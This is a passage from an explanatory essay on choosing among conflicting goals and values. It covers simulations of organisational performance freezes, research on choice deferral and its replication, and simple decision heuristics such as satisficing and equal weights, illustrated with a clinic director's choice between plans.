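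Jensen is right that a manager cannot maximize several goals at once, but the manager can still make a reasoned decision by ruling out every option that is worse than another, a test called maximality. The greater danger is that this test does not rule out the firm's present position, so the manager never has a reason to leave it.

Adopting a single goal doesn't remove the problem either. Ethiraj and Levinthal imagine a firm where everyone wants to maximize the cash it earns over the years. A salesperson can't work out how one more phone call will affect that total, so the firm sets more immediate targets, such as finding new customers and keeping old ones. These targets then compete for the salesperson's time. Marshall Meyer reported in 2002 that firms commonly had fifty to sixty top-level performance measures. Such measures often conflict. An earlier review by Meyer and Gupta cites correlations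 between −0.14 and −0.23 among standard measures of financial return, so a firm that did well on one tended to do slightly worse on another.

### A firm with 24 decisions

Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated firms that pursue between one and eight goals. Each firm makes 24 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to look for customers by cold calling, and every decision affects every goal. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for how much a yes or a no on each decision contributes to each goal. A firm's score on a goal is the average of its 24 contributions. Because the computer draws the numbers separately for each goal, the goals are only weakly correlated.

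In each period, the firm tries to improve:

1. It reverses one decision, chosen at random.
2. It compares its score on each goal with the score before the change.
3. It keeps the change if no goal has suffered, and otherwise goes back.

This is the veto rule applied to goals instead of values. Every decision affects every goal, so a change that hurts none of them almost always helps them all.

In a "simple" organization, each decision's contribution does not depend on the others. In a "complex" one, the computer adds 120 links, so each contribution also depends on an average of five other decisions. For example, cold calls work better if the firm has bought a good list of customers.

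The firms started with an average score of about 0.5. After 250 periods, simple organizations with one goal averaged about 0.66, and those with two averaged about 0.58. Those with eight had not improved, which Ethiraj and Levinthal call a performance freeze.

Complex organizations with eight goals also stalled. With one, two or four goals, complex organizations did slightly better than simple ones in the main results, which Ethiraj and Levinthal explain by noting that links between decisions can move a firm out of a poor arrangement. The article's abstract, however, states that these links make the problem worse. The number of goals mattered much more than the links, and the general pattern held when the two researchers varied the number of decisions, departments and links.

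### Why all-round improvements become rare

Simple probability explains most of these results. If the goals are uncorrelated, a random change has an even chance of helping each one. It helps two goals at once a quarter of the time, and eight goals once in 256 tries.

In a simple organization, the final scores follow from the same reasoning. With one goal, the firm eventually finds the better setting of each decision, and the better of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages two-thirds. With two goals, one setting is better for both goals half the time, and the firm ends up with that setting. The other half of the time the goals disagree, so the firm keeps whatever setting it started with, which averages one-half. The overall average is seven-twelfths, or 0.58. With G goals, it is:

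1/2 + (1/6) × (1/2)^(G − 1)

The table gives the results of this formula for a simple organization. The last column shows what the same organization would score if it kept every change that raised the average of its goals.

| Goals | Chance that a change helps them all | Final score if any goal can block a change | Final score if the firm averages its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
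| 2 | 25% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.50 | 0.56 |

With eight goals, about 91 percent of firms are stuck from the start because none of the 24 possible changes would help every goal.

### The rule behind the freeze

The last column of the table also falls as goals are added, because a firm can't satisfy eight unrelated goals as well as it can satisfy one. But a firm that averages its goals keeps improving, so the freeze comes from the rule for accepting changes, and a firm with many goals can avoid it by using another rule.

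Ethiraj and Levinthal assume that managers cannot add up the effects of each decision, and accept that the problem would be trivial if they could. They cite evidence that people struggle to combine even sums of money. Many people keep separate mental budgets for food, clothes and entertainment, and treat a gain in one as unavailable for the others. This evidence is good, but it concerns what people do in their heads. A firm that had agreed how much weight to give each goal could add up the effects in a spreadsheet, so the assumption is most plausible for firms that cannot agree on weights.

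They also describe their rule as the one in Simon's 1955 paper, but this seems to read Simon too strictly. Simon's chooser wants an acceptable result on each goal and can let a score fall as long as it stays acceptable. If the clinic's director regarded 60 as good enough for health, the clinic could move from plan A, at (80, 20), to a plan at (70, 50). The simulated firms would reject that move because it lowers health by ten points.

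The freeze also depends on changing one decision at a time. The 24 decisions allow more than 16 million arrangements. With eight goals, on average about 65,000 of them are better than the firm's starting arrangement on every goal, but almost none of those differ from it in only one decision. Suppose one change at the clinic would raise health by ten points and lower fairness by four, and another would raise fairness by ten and lower health by four. The veto rule blocks each change on its own, although making both would raise both scores by six.

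Ethiraj and Levinthal tested larger steps by letting managers change a quarter of the firm's decisions at once, every 25 periods, but the freeze remained. A random package of changes is no more likely than a single change to help all eight goals. In a simple organization, ten attempts would have only about a 4 percent chance of finding one that does. Larger steps help only if managers have some idea which changes belong together.

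### Three ways out of the freeze

Ethiraj and Levinthal tested three remedies, each of which hides some of the goals from the people making decisions. They used complex organizations with four departments that each make six decisions, and judged every organization by its average score on all its goals.

- **One goal only.** The whole firm pursues a single goal throughout and ignores the rest.
- **Different goals for different departments.** Each department pursues one of four goals, or two of eight.
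- **One goal at a time.** The whole firm pursues one goal and then moves on to the next, every 63 periods with four goals and every 32 with eight.

All three remedies beat the veto rule. With four goals they did about equally well, but with eight, dividing the goals among departments worked best because every goal then had somebody working on it. The gains were small. In the final comparison, no remedy averaged more than 0.56, from a start of about 0.5. A simple organization with four uncorrelated goals would reach about 0.54 by pursuing one and ignoring the rest. That is better than the 0.52 it would reach under the veto rule, but worse than the 0.58 it would reach by averaging the goals, if it can combine them.

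The best remedy depends on how the goals are related. A firm can pursue one goal if progress on it tends to improve the others, but when goals conflict, rotating among them works better because pursuing only one harms the rest. Dividing the goals among departments works less well when the departments' decisions strongly affect one another, because each department keeps undoing the others' work.

Komatsu, a Japanese maker of earth-moving equipment, rotated its goals under its chief executive, Ryoichi Kawai. The company concentrated on quality in the early 1960s, on costs from 1965 to 1970 and on expanding abroad in the 1970s. It returned to costs in the late 1970s and began to widen its product range in the early 1980s. The case shows that a large firm can rotate its goals, but not that doing so caused Komatsu's success.

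When a firm in the simulation rotated to a new goal, the average score fell sharply because the firm began to lose what it had gained on the previous one. With eight goals, 32 periods were also too few to make much progress on any of them. If the clinic spent one year on health and the next on fairness, it could lose most of the first year's gains unless the director protected them, for example by setting a minimum score for health.

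The comparison of these remedies averages all the goals with equal weight, so it relies on a weighted sum that a pluralist might not accept. Ethiraj and Levinthal say they use the average only to report results, but a director who thinks health and fairness cannot be added has no reason to call 0.54 better than 0.52. The remedies also often make some goals worse, which the veto rule forbids. When a simple organization pursues one of four uncorrelated goals, the other three all avoid a decline only about one time in eight.

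### Evidence from French manufacturers

Real firms seem to slow down rather than stop. *What do multiple objectives really mean for performance?* (Obloj and Sengul, 2020) uses data on the goals and performance of French manufacturers. Firms did better on a measure, such as costs or revenue, if they had made it an explicit goal, but worse the more other goals they pursued at the same time. This held for most of the goals, and in both simple and complex organizations.

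According to Boston College, where Sengul then worked, firms lost about half of the gain from setting a goal because they were also pursuing other goals. That loss is substantial, but a firm in a performance freeze would lose the whole gain.

Obloj and Sengul also found that firms that set goals for both market share and costs managed the trade-off between the two much better than firms that set a goal for only one or neither. Sengul explains in *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* that a firm's results on two goals move together more closely when it pursues both at once. Sengul thinks such firms look for actions that serve both goals, such as a change in production that improves quality without reducing efficiency. This is plausible, but results that move together can also fall together, so the pattern alone does not prove that results improved on both goals.

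The loss was also smaller in firms that paid for performance or whose managers met often in person, and larger in firms that relied on information technology to coordinate. The finding about pay is a little surprising, because strong rewards for measured tasks can draw effort away from everything else. Perhaps these firms rewarded several goals at once.

These results come from comparing firms that chose their own goals. A firm may announce a goal of raising revenue because it already expects revenue to rise, which would make goals look more effective than they are. Firms in trouble may also adopt long lists of goals, and the lists would then look like the cause. Assigning goals at random would settle this, but few manufacturers would take part in such an experiment.

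### Managers who share every goal

Dividing the goals among managers is not always best. *Common purpose advantage* (Durand and Munro-Clark, 2026) compares simulated firms whose managers each pursue one goal with firms whose managers all pursue every goal. When managers worked separately, the firms that divided the goals did better, as Ethiraj and Levinthal's results would suggest. But when managers could copy good practices from one another, the firms with shared goals sometimes did better.

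Copying a colleague's way of working helps because it can change many decisions at once, and the colleague has already tested it. Managers who share the same goals can also judge a practice by the same standards, whereas a manager who cares only about costs may copy something that harms quality.

In a Strategic Management Society summary, Durand lists several conditions for the advantage. The firm needs enough managers, and they must start with moderately different strategies, since managers with identical strategies have nothing to learn from one another. The firm must also have fewer than five goals, because with five or more, too few practices look better on all of them. Finally, conditions outside the firm must be fairly stable, because managers who have all adopted similar practices adapt badly to a shock in a very turbulent market.

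Like the performance freeze, this result comes from simulated firms, so it doesn't establish that five goals is the limit for real ones. But it fits the French evidence that meetings reduce the drawbacks of having several goals. Since the clinic has only two values and several branches, the result also suggests that the director could ask every branch to pursue both health and fairness, and arrange for the branches to visit one another.

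### People who put off choosing

A person with several values may also fail to act even when they follow no veto rule. Psychologists have studied this by offering people options that are hard to compare and the chance to wait.

People do not always get stuck when two options seem equally good. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes an experiment by Paul Slovic with pairs of gift packages, each containing cash and a book of coupons. Participants first filled in a missing amount that would make two packages equally attractive, and a week later they had to choose between them. Indifferent participants would have split about evenly, but 88 percent chose the package that was better on the component they considered more important, cash or coupons. They apparently wanted a reason for their choice and used the more important component to break the tie.

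When people are free to wait, however, a conflict between values may lead them to do so, as Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir proposed in *Choice under Conflict* (1992). In one experiment, some participants chose between a 65 percent chance of $15 and a 30 percent chance of $35. Others chose between the same 65 percent chance of $15 and a 65 percent chance of $14, which is clearly worse. Everyone could pay $1 to add another gamble, drawn at random from a list they had seen.

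Someone who gives each gamble a single value should be no more willing to pay for another gamble when choosing between the chances of $15 and $35 than when choosing between the chances of $15 and $14. Both pairs include the same chance of $15, and the chance of $35 is at least as good an alternative as the chance of $14. But participants asked for another gamble more often when the two they had were hard to compare. Students choosing between a cheap apartment far from campus and a more expensive one nearby behaved similarly.

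Their best-known experiment asked people to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale. When the only offer was a popular Sony CD player at $99, well below its list price, 66 percent said they would buy it and 34 percent would wait, as UXmatters' *The nature of choice sets and their affect on decision making* (2011) reports. Other participants could also buy a better Aiwa player at $169, an equally good bargain. Only 27 percent chose the Sony, 27 percent chose the Aiwa, and 46 percent waited. When the second player was instead an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105, only 24 percent waited.

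Adding a good option therefore increased waiting, and adding a poor one reduced it. Neither should happen if shoppers choose whatever has the highest value, counting waiting as one of the options. But shoppers may have waited more after seeing a second bargain because two in one window suggested that bargains are common, which is a good reason to keep looking.

The psychologist Sudeep Bhatia explains such results with a simple model in which people defer a choice if they have not made it by a certain point (Medical Xpress, *People more likely to defer making decisions the longer they wait*, 2016). They may miss that point when the options are hard to compare. On this account, people may defer without deciding to wait, because they run out of time or patience while still comparing the options.

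### Doubts about the deferral experiments

The evidence that conflict causes delay has become much weaker. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson, 2023) reviews the published data and reports 40 new experiments with 26,703 participants. Some closely repeated the original experiments, and others tested the same idea in new ways. The results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings replicate. Simonson also co-wrote the 1993 article that presented conflict as a cause of delay.

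Conflict may still delay some choices, but after the new results the CD player percentages are not a reliable measure of how strong the effect is. The results also weaken any theory of choice that depends on a large effect.

The importance of a choice may matter more than conflict between the options. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more often than unimportant ones, whether or not the options conflicted. They did so even when waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. Importance made no difference when one option was clearly better than the rest. A clinic director might therefore delay choosing between A and B mainly because patients' health is at stake, but would probably not delay choosing the clearly better A-plus over A.

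Research on choice overload, the idea that too many options discourage people from choosing, has followed a similar course. In an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, a shop offered tastings of either 6 or 24 jams. About 30 percent of the customers who stopped at the small display later bought jam, compared with 3 percent at the large one. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero, but the results varied widely between experiments.

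Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman tried to explain this variation in 2015, using 99 results from 7,202 participants. They found that larger selections do cause trouble under some conditions:

- the options are hard to compare, for example because none is clearly best
- the task is difficult, for example because time is short
- people are unsure what they want
- people want to reach a decision with little effort

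An average effect close to zero is compatible with this, because a wide selection helps people who know what they want. These experiments varied the number of options, not the number of values, so they are only indirect evidence about the clinic. But a director with no settled trade-off rate is also unsure what to want, and could find forty plans harder to choose from than five.

### When two strong values collide

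Conflict can also make people think harder. In 1986 the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed a value pluralism model of political reasoning, in which people look for an easy way out of a conflict between values. If one value matters much more to them than the other, they follow it and play down what they are giving up. When both values matter a lot and about equally, they cannot do this and are more likely to reason in what Tetlock calls an integratively complex way, acknowledging both sides and working out how they fit together.

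To test this, Tetlock asked people to rank a list of values and write down their thoughts about several public policies. People tended to write in more complex ways about issues that set two of their highly ranked values against each other. The people with the sharpest conflicts produced the most careful reasoning, which is nearly the opposite of what Jensen expected. But the study measured how people reasoned, not whether they made better decisions or made them in time.

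Tetlock, Randall Peterson and Jennifer Lerner revised the model in 1996 to allow for other responses, such as postponing the decision or passing it to somebody else. People may do this because trade-offs between important values are unpleasant to make and awkward to defend in public. For example, a politician who will anger one group by raising a tax and another by closing a hospital has a reason to appoint a commission instead of choosing.

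People may also think worse of a decision-maker for deliberating. In an experiment that Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a transplant to save a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of an administrator who took a long time to decide than of one who decided quickly, even if both saved the boy. When the administrator had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of one who took a long time. A director who wants to weigh money against lives may therefore avoid doing so openly, although avoiding the comparison can lead to preventable deaths, as the example of the hospital that overpaid for some treatments shows.

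### Delay that buys information

Waiting is reasonable if it might reveal something that would change the choice and the likely improvement is worth the delay. A director with a preferential gap can apply this test without settling on a single set of weights.

Suppose plan A scores (80, 20) for certain, while plan B has an even chance of scoring (60, 80) or (20, 40). A month-long survey would show how B will turn out, but the delay would lower either plan's health and fairness scores by one point each. If the director waits, the clinic will choose B after a good result and A after a bad one. The table shows the average totals at the two ends of the director's range of weights on health.

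| Choice | Average total at 0.3 | Average total at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A now | 38 | 62 |
| B now | 54 | 46 |
| Wait for the survey | 55 | 63 |

The director cannot rank A against B today, but waiting is better than either at every weight in the range. Waiting is also easy to defend to patients, because the survey will show which plan is better at every weight the director takes seriously.

Now suppose B's health score is certain to be 20, and the survey can show only whether its fairness score is 75 or 85. The director would still be unable to rank B against A after either result. If the clinic waits, it will face the same choice, but each option will score one point lower on each value. Choosing either option after the survey is therefore worse than choosing it now, so waiting is a mistake whatever the right weights are.

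People seem to pay for information of little use. Shafir and colleagues discuss an experiment in which students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those told they had passed, 54 percent would buy it, as would 57 percent of those told they had failed. Of those who would not learn the result for two days, only 32 percent would buy it at once, and 61 percent would pay $5 to keep the offer open until they knew.

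Different students answered each version, so some of those who paid may have wanted the holiday only if they had passed, or only if they had failed. But Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 and found a similar pattern even when the same people answered every version. One explanation is that students who passed wanted to celebrate and students who failed wanted consolation, while those who didn't know had no definite reason to go.

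A director can guard against this kind of delay by asking, before ordering a survey, what the clinic would do after each possible result. If A and B would remain unranked whatever the result, the director can pick one today. If some results would show which plan is better, the director can set a date for the decision and say in advance which plan the clinic will adopt if the survey is inconclusive. Otherwise the clinic will continue with last year's plan, even if nobody has chosen it.

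## Simple rules for several values and how well they do

A clinic director who must adopt a plan this week but hasn't decided how much weight to give health and fairness can choose by a simple rule. Psychologists call such rules heuristics. They save effort by letting people ignore some information about the options, or avoid working out how much of one value makes up for a loss of another.

### Good enough on every value

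Simon proposed in 1955 that choosers set a minimum for each value, examine the options one at a time, and take the first that meets every minimum. Psychologists now call this satisficing. With a minimum of 40 on both values, the director rejects every version of plan A for scoring too low on fairness and plan B for scoring too low on health, and accepts the compromise, plan C, which scores 45 on each. Satisficing can therefore lead to a plan that would not have the highest weighted sum under any weights.

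With a minimum of 20 on both values, all five plans pass and the director takes whichever comes first. If that is A-minus, the director never learns that A and A-plus are better. With a minimum of 50, no plan passes. The director can then lower the minimums until C passes, or keep them and look for new plans. Simon expected people's standards to rise when acceptable options are easy to find and to fall when they are not.

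In one of Simon's examples, a house seller receives offers one at a time and must answer each before seeing the next. Accepting $16,000 can then be rational even though someone might pay $25,000. Simon showed that the best minimum for each day is the average price the seller can expect after refusing that day's offers. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must accept the last. The third offer averages $15,000, so that is the minimum for the second day. The second offer has a 50% chance of exceeding $15,000, and averages $17,500 when it does. Otherwise, the seller refuses it and can expect $15,000 from the third. A seller who reaches the second day can therefore expect an average of $16,250, which is the minimum for the first day.

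Simon doubted that real sellers do this calculation. He thought they start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust, without working out any probabilities. A director with several values couldn't do this calculation, because averaging future plans into one expected value requires weights for those values, which the director doesn't have.

### Priority, elimination and equal weights

The priority rule ranks options by one value, as in the earlier health-first ranking, and uses the other values only to break ties. It selects A-plus if health comes first and B if fairness does.

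Choosing on the first value alone can go badly wrong when the best options on that value are almost equal. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, gave participants four gambles with the same four chances of winning but different prizes. The most likely outcome had a probability of 86 percent, and the gambles paid 7.76, 7.78, 7.06 and 7.88 if it occurred. Someone who looked only at that outcome would take the fourth gamble, which paid very little otherwise and averaged 6.93. Picking at random would have averaged 7.06, and the first gamble averaged 7.67.

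A looser version of the rule treats small differences as ties. If differences of up to 0.5 count as ties here, the decision-maker moves on to the next most likely outcome and chooses the first gamble. But ignoring small differences can make preferences circular, as it did for the recruit who ignored them in pay.

Elimination by aspects, which Amos Tversky described in 1972, goes through the values instead of the options. In the version that Payne and colleagues used, the chooser starts with the most important value, drops every option below a cutoff, and moves to the next value until one option remains. With cutoffs of 40, the director chooses C whichever value comes first. With cutoffs of 50, no plan passes on both values, so the order matters. If the director starts with health, the three versions of A remain, and the rule can't choose between them because all three fall below the fairness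 cutoff. Only B remains if the director starts with fairness.

The last rule adds the scores with equal weights, which puts A-plus first, as before.

The table shows how many judgments about values each rule needs, apart from scoring the plans. The count for the full function is based on the earlier method of three halfway questions per value, plus questions about weights.

| Rule | Judgments for two values | Judgments for ten values | Plan chosen |
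|---|---|---|---|
| Full additive function | 7 | 39 | A-plus or B, depending on the weights |
| Elimination | 3 | 19 | C, with cutoffs of 40 |
| Satisficing | 2 | 10 | C, with minimums of 40 |
| Priority | 1 | 9 | A-plus if health comes first, B if fairness does |
| Equal weights | 0 | 0 | A-plus |

Equal weights require further judgments unless the scales are already comparable. Suppose one university applicant has an admissions test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers makes the grades almost irrelevant, and the first applicant wins. If the university instead rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1 across the range of serious applicants, 500 to 800 on the test and 3.0 to 4.0 in grades, the second applicant wins by 1.30 to 1.13.

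### Why rough weights often work

That pair of applicants comes from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 article in which the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared expert judgment with several kinds of weighted sum. One test used the records of graduate students at the University of Oregon to predict how their teachers would later rate them. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the teachers' later ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the quality of each student's previous college correlated at 0.48. Predictions from regression, the standard statistical method of estimating the best weights from past cases, correlated at only 0.38 when Dawes tested the weights on new cases.

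Across four such studies, the judges' correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.37, and those for equal weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.60. Regression beat equal weights in one of the four. Weights that a computer drew at random, with only their signs fixed in advance, also did better on average than the judges.

Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients survived, but a weighted sum of the features they had coded did predict survival.

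Equal weights work because many different weightings give similar results, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". Suppose one person counts health twice as much as fairness and another does the opposite. If health and fairness are unrelated across the available plans and vary equally, the two people's totals still have a correlation of 0.80. More generally, if *r* is the correlation between health and fairness, the correlation between the totals is:

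(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

At *r* = 0.5 this is 0.93, so the weights hardly matter. At *r* = −0.5 it falls to 0.50, and at *r* = −0.8 it is zero. Dawes warned that the flat maximum seems to hold only if the measures are not negatively related. This is a serious limitation for hard choices between values, because once the director has removed the dominated plans, any plan with more health has less fairness, and the weights matter most.

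### One good reason against many

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have made the best-known case for the priority rule. Their version, Take The Best, predicts which of two things scores higher on some outcome. It checks clues, called cues, one at a time, starting with the one that has been right most often, and stops at the first cue that favours one of the two.

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the rule with homelessness in American cities. The best cue is whether a city has rent control. Los Angeles has it and Chicago does not, so the rule correctly predicts more homelessness per head in Los Angeles. Los Angeles and New York match on the first five cues, so the rule uses the sixth, the amount of public housing, and correctly predicts more homelessness in Los Angeles. The rule wrongly predicts more homelessness in New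 York than in Chicago, as does adding up all six cues.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rule on 20 sets of real data, on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries and school dropout rates. The sets contained between 11 and 395 cases and between 3 and 19 cues. Each method learned from half of the cases and then made predictions about the other half. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report the averages:

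| Method | Cues used | Correct on cases it learned from | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take The Best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Cues in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fits the known cases best but loses nine points on new ones because it overfits, meaning that some of the patterns it finds occur in the sample only by chance. Take The Best loses only four points.

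This was an easy test for Take The Best. Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, points out that the data on dropout rates covered only 57 schools, and regression had to estimate the weights of 18 cues from fewer than 30 of them. Regression could not be expected to do well with so little data. Gigerenzer and colleagues also report that a more complex statistical method, which estimates how the cues depend on one another, beat Take The Best by up to three percentage points on average.

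A larger test found a small advantage for the standard methods. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann used 63 data sets and a form of regression designed for choosing between two options. After learning from half of the cases, regression was right 74.7 percent of the time, Take The Best 74.3 percent, a single cue 73.4 percent, and counting the cues in favour of each option 72.5 percent. With very few examples to learn from, counting cues generally did best, so it may suit a chooser who has made only a handful of similar decisions.

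### When a simple rule matches a weighted sum

When each cue is a yes or no, the priority rule gives the same answers as a weighted sum in which each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, as with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Gigerenzer and colleagues found such weights in 4 of the 20 data sets. Scores from 0 to 100 require weights that fall much more steeply, such as the earlier 101 to 1. Both the priority rule and equal weights amount to particular patterns of weights, so *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) uses them as starting points for statistical methods that learn the weights from data.

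Another helpful condition is cumulative dominance, which requires only an order of importance. Suppose the director thinks a point of health is worth at least as much as a point of fairness, but won't say how much more. One plan is then at least as good as another if it has at least as much health and at least as high a total of the two scores. A-plus passes this test against every other plan because it has the most health and the highest total, 105. The director can therefore identify the best plan from that one judgment, without setting exact weights.

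Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth (2006), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice*, study this condition for options with yes-or-no features. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, found that ordinary dominance, cumulative dominance and steeply falling weights were all common in 51 real data sets. This helps explain why simple rules do so well, and also suggests that many of the choices in these tests were easy.

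### Effort, accuracy and time

Payne and colleagues measured effort by breaking each rule into small mental steps, such as reading a score, adding two numbers or dropping an option. They used a computer to apply ten rules to thousands of random problems with two, five or eight options and two, five or eight values. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0 meant a rule did no better than chance and 1 meant it chose as well as a weighted sum with the correct weights. The table shows the results when there was no time limit.

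| Rule | Average steps | Similar weights, some options dominated | Unequal weights, some options dominated | Similar weights, none dominated | Unequal weights, none dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Priority | 60 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Elimination | 82–88 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
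| Satisficing | 49–61 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Equal weighting loses more than half its accuracy when the easy, dominated options are removed, as we would expect from the flat maximum. The priority rule loses much less, especially when one value matters far more than the rest. Satisficing is barely better than chance without dominated options. But every option in these problems was available from the start, whereas Simon's house seller could not wait to compare all the offers.

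A tight limit of 50 steps changed the ranking of the methods. The weighted sum often ran out of time before it had examined every option, and its accuracy fell to between 0.12 and 0.28. Elimination's accuracy stayed between 0.48 and 0.65, and it was best or equal best in three of the four kinds of problem. Looking briefly at every option helps, even if that means ignoring some values.

People seem to adapt in a similar way. Payne and colleagues asked participants to choose among gambles, sometimes with a 15-second limit, and recorded what information they looked at. When one outcome was much more likely than the others, participants spent more of their time on it and compared the gambles outcome by outcome. Over the first half of the decisions, the time limit reduced their accuracy from 0.63 to 0.33. Over the second half, accuracy was 0.63 with the limit and 0.61 without it, so participants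 had apparently learned to cope with the limit.

### Values have no answer key

These tests all need a correct answer to compare with. Researchers can check a predicted homelessness rate against a city's actual rate, but they have no similar way to check whether the clinic should prefer A-plus to C. Payne and colleagues tested choices between options with several values, but they scored each rule against a weighted sum, a standard that a pluralist who rejects weighted sums has no reason to accept.

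Todd and Gigerenzer argue that researchers should judge simple rules by how well they work in the world, not by whether they obey the laws of logic and probability. That is sensible advice for predicting homelessness. But when the question is what counts as working well, as it is for the clinic, somebody has to answer it before researchers can test the rules.

Feedback on how to weigh the values is missing for the same reason. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto in which participants judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. Participants gradually used the priority rule more when the correct answers mostly followed it, and less when the answers mostly followed a weighted sum. A director who chooses A-plus will find out how healthy the patients are, but not whether fairness should have counted for more.

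Dawes recommends equal weights even when there is no measurable outcome, and gives an example from Denver. In 1974 the city's police wanted bullets that stopped attackers better, and civil liberties groups objected that these would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers which effects of a bullet mattered, and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each one. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal weights. The winning bullet was better at stopping attackers than the one the police already used, and less likely to injure people. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

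This is a good argument for separating facts from values, but a weaker one for equal weights. The new bullet was better than the old one on both sides' concerns, so it would have won whatever the weights. The effect of equal weights also depends on how people divide up the list of concerns. The experts' ratings for injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so giving each of the three concerns a third of the weight counts harm about twice as much as stopping power. Similarly, a clinic that split health into physical and mental health could double the weight on health without anyone deciding to.

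Walasek and Brown would allow trade-offs only between qualities that serve the same broader value. If being outgoing and being conscientious both make someone a better teacher, a university can add them up when it wants a good teacher. It cannot add teaching to research in this way, and has to choose based on only one of them. The priority rule can do this, but it doesn't specify which value to put first.

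Even without knowing the right weight on health, the director can work out how far each plan might fall short of the best one. If the weight could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, A-plus falls short by at most 22.5 points, B by at most 27.5, and C by at most 20.5, although C is never the best plan. This gives the director some reason to use minimums of 40 if avoiding a large mistake matters more than having a chance of the best result.

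### Graduates who wanted the best job

In 2006 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Barry Schwartz published a study of 548 graduating students from 11 universities who were looking for work. The students answered a questionnaire on whether they usually try to get the best or settle for something good enough. Those who tried to get the best found jobs with starting salaries about 20 percent higher than the others, but they were less satisfied with the jobs and felt worse during the search.

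Whether they did better depends on how much satisfaction matters compared with pay, so judging the results requires weighing the two, as the subjects had to. The study also doesn't show that seeking the best causes dissatisfaction, because anxious people might both search harder and enjoy their jobs less.

Critics also doubt the questionnaire, which asks about high standards but also about finding decisions difficult and constantly checking for alternatives. People who find decisions difficult may be unhappy for that reason alone. In 2008 Dalia Diab, Michael Gillespie and Scott Highhouse developed a scale that concentrates on wanting the best, and scores on it were unrelated to life satisfaction. If they are right, the director can look for the best plan without becoming miserable, as long as the search ends.

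The study compares ways of searching. It offers little evidence on whether people should have one value or several, because a monist can stop at the first job with enough total utility, and a pluralist can keep looking for one that no other job dominates.

### One standard behind several rules

Simon accepted that judging which of two procedures is more rational usually requires a broader standard that covers both. Monists can supply that standard and still recommend thinking in terms of several values, because a standard of right choice need not be a procedure for choosing. The philosopher Eugene Bales made this distinction in 1971 to defend utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. He argued that utilitarianism could be correct about what makes acts right even if nobody could use it to make decisions.

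R. M. Hare developed the idea into a two-level theory in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles such as keeping promises and treating others fairly. At the critical level, they choose those principles by their consequences and settle conflicts between principles. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who would need only the critical level. People need both levels because they have limited time and easily make excuses for themselves.

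Peter Railton added in 1984 that a person need not think about consequences even in the background. His example is a husband who looks after his wife because he loves her, but who would change how he lives if he came to think it was morally indefensible.

In a simulation by Payne and colleagues, choosers who had only 50 steps and used elimination got more weighted value than those who tried to calculate it. Someone who believed the weighted sum was the correct standard would therefore have had good reason not to calculate it.

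One objection is that people may abandon a rule under pressure if they follow it only for its results. Suppose the director sets a minimum of 40 for fairness because the clinic tends to overestimate gains in health. A plan is then estimated to score 95 for health and 38 for fairness. Making an exception would mean relying on the kind of estimate that the rule was meant to guard against. Suppose such exceptions gain five points when the estimate is right and lose ten when it is wrong. If the estimate is right 40 percent of the time, exceptions lose four points on average, so the director should keep the rule. If it is right 90 percent of the time, they gain 3.5 points on average, so by the single standard the director should make the exception.

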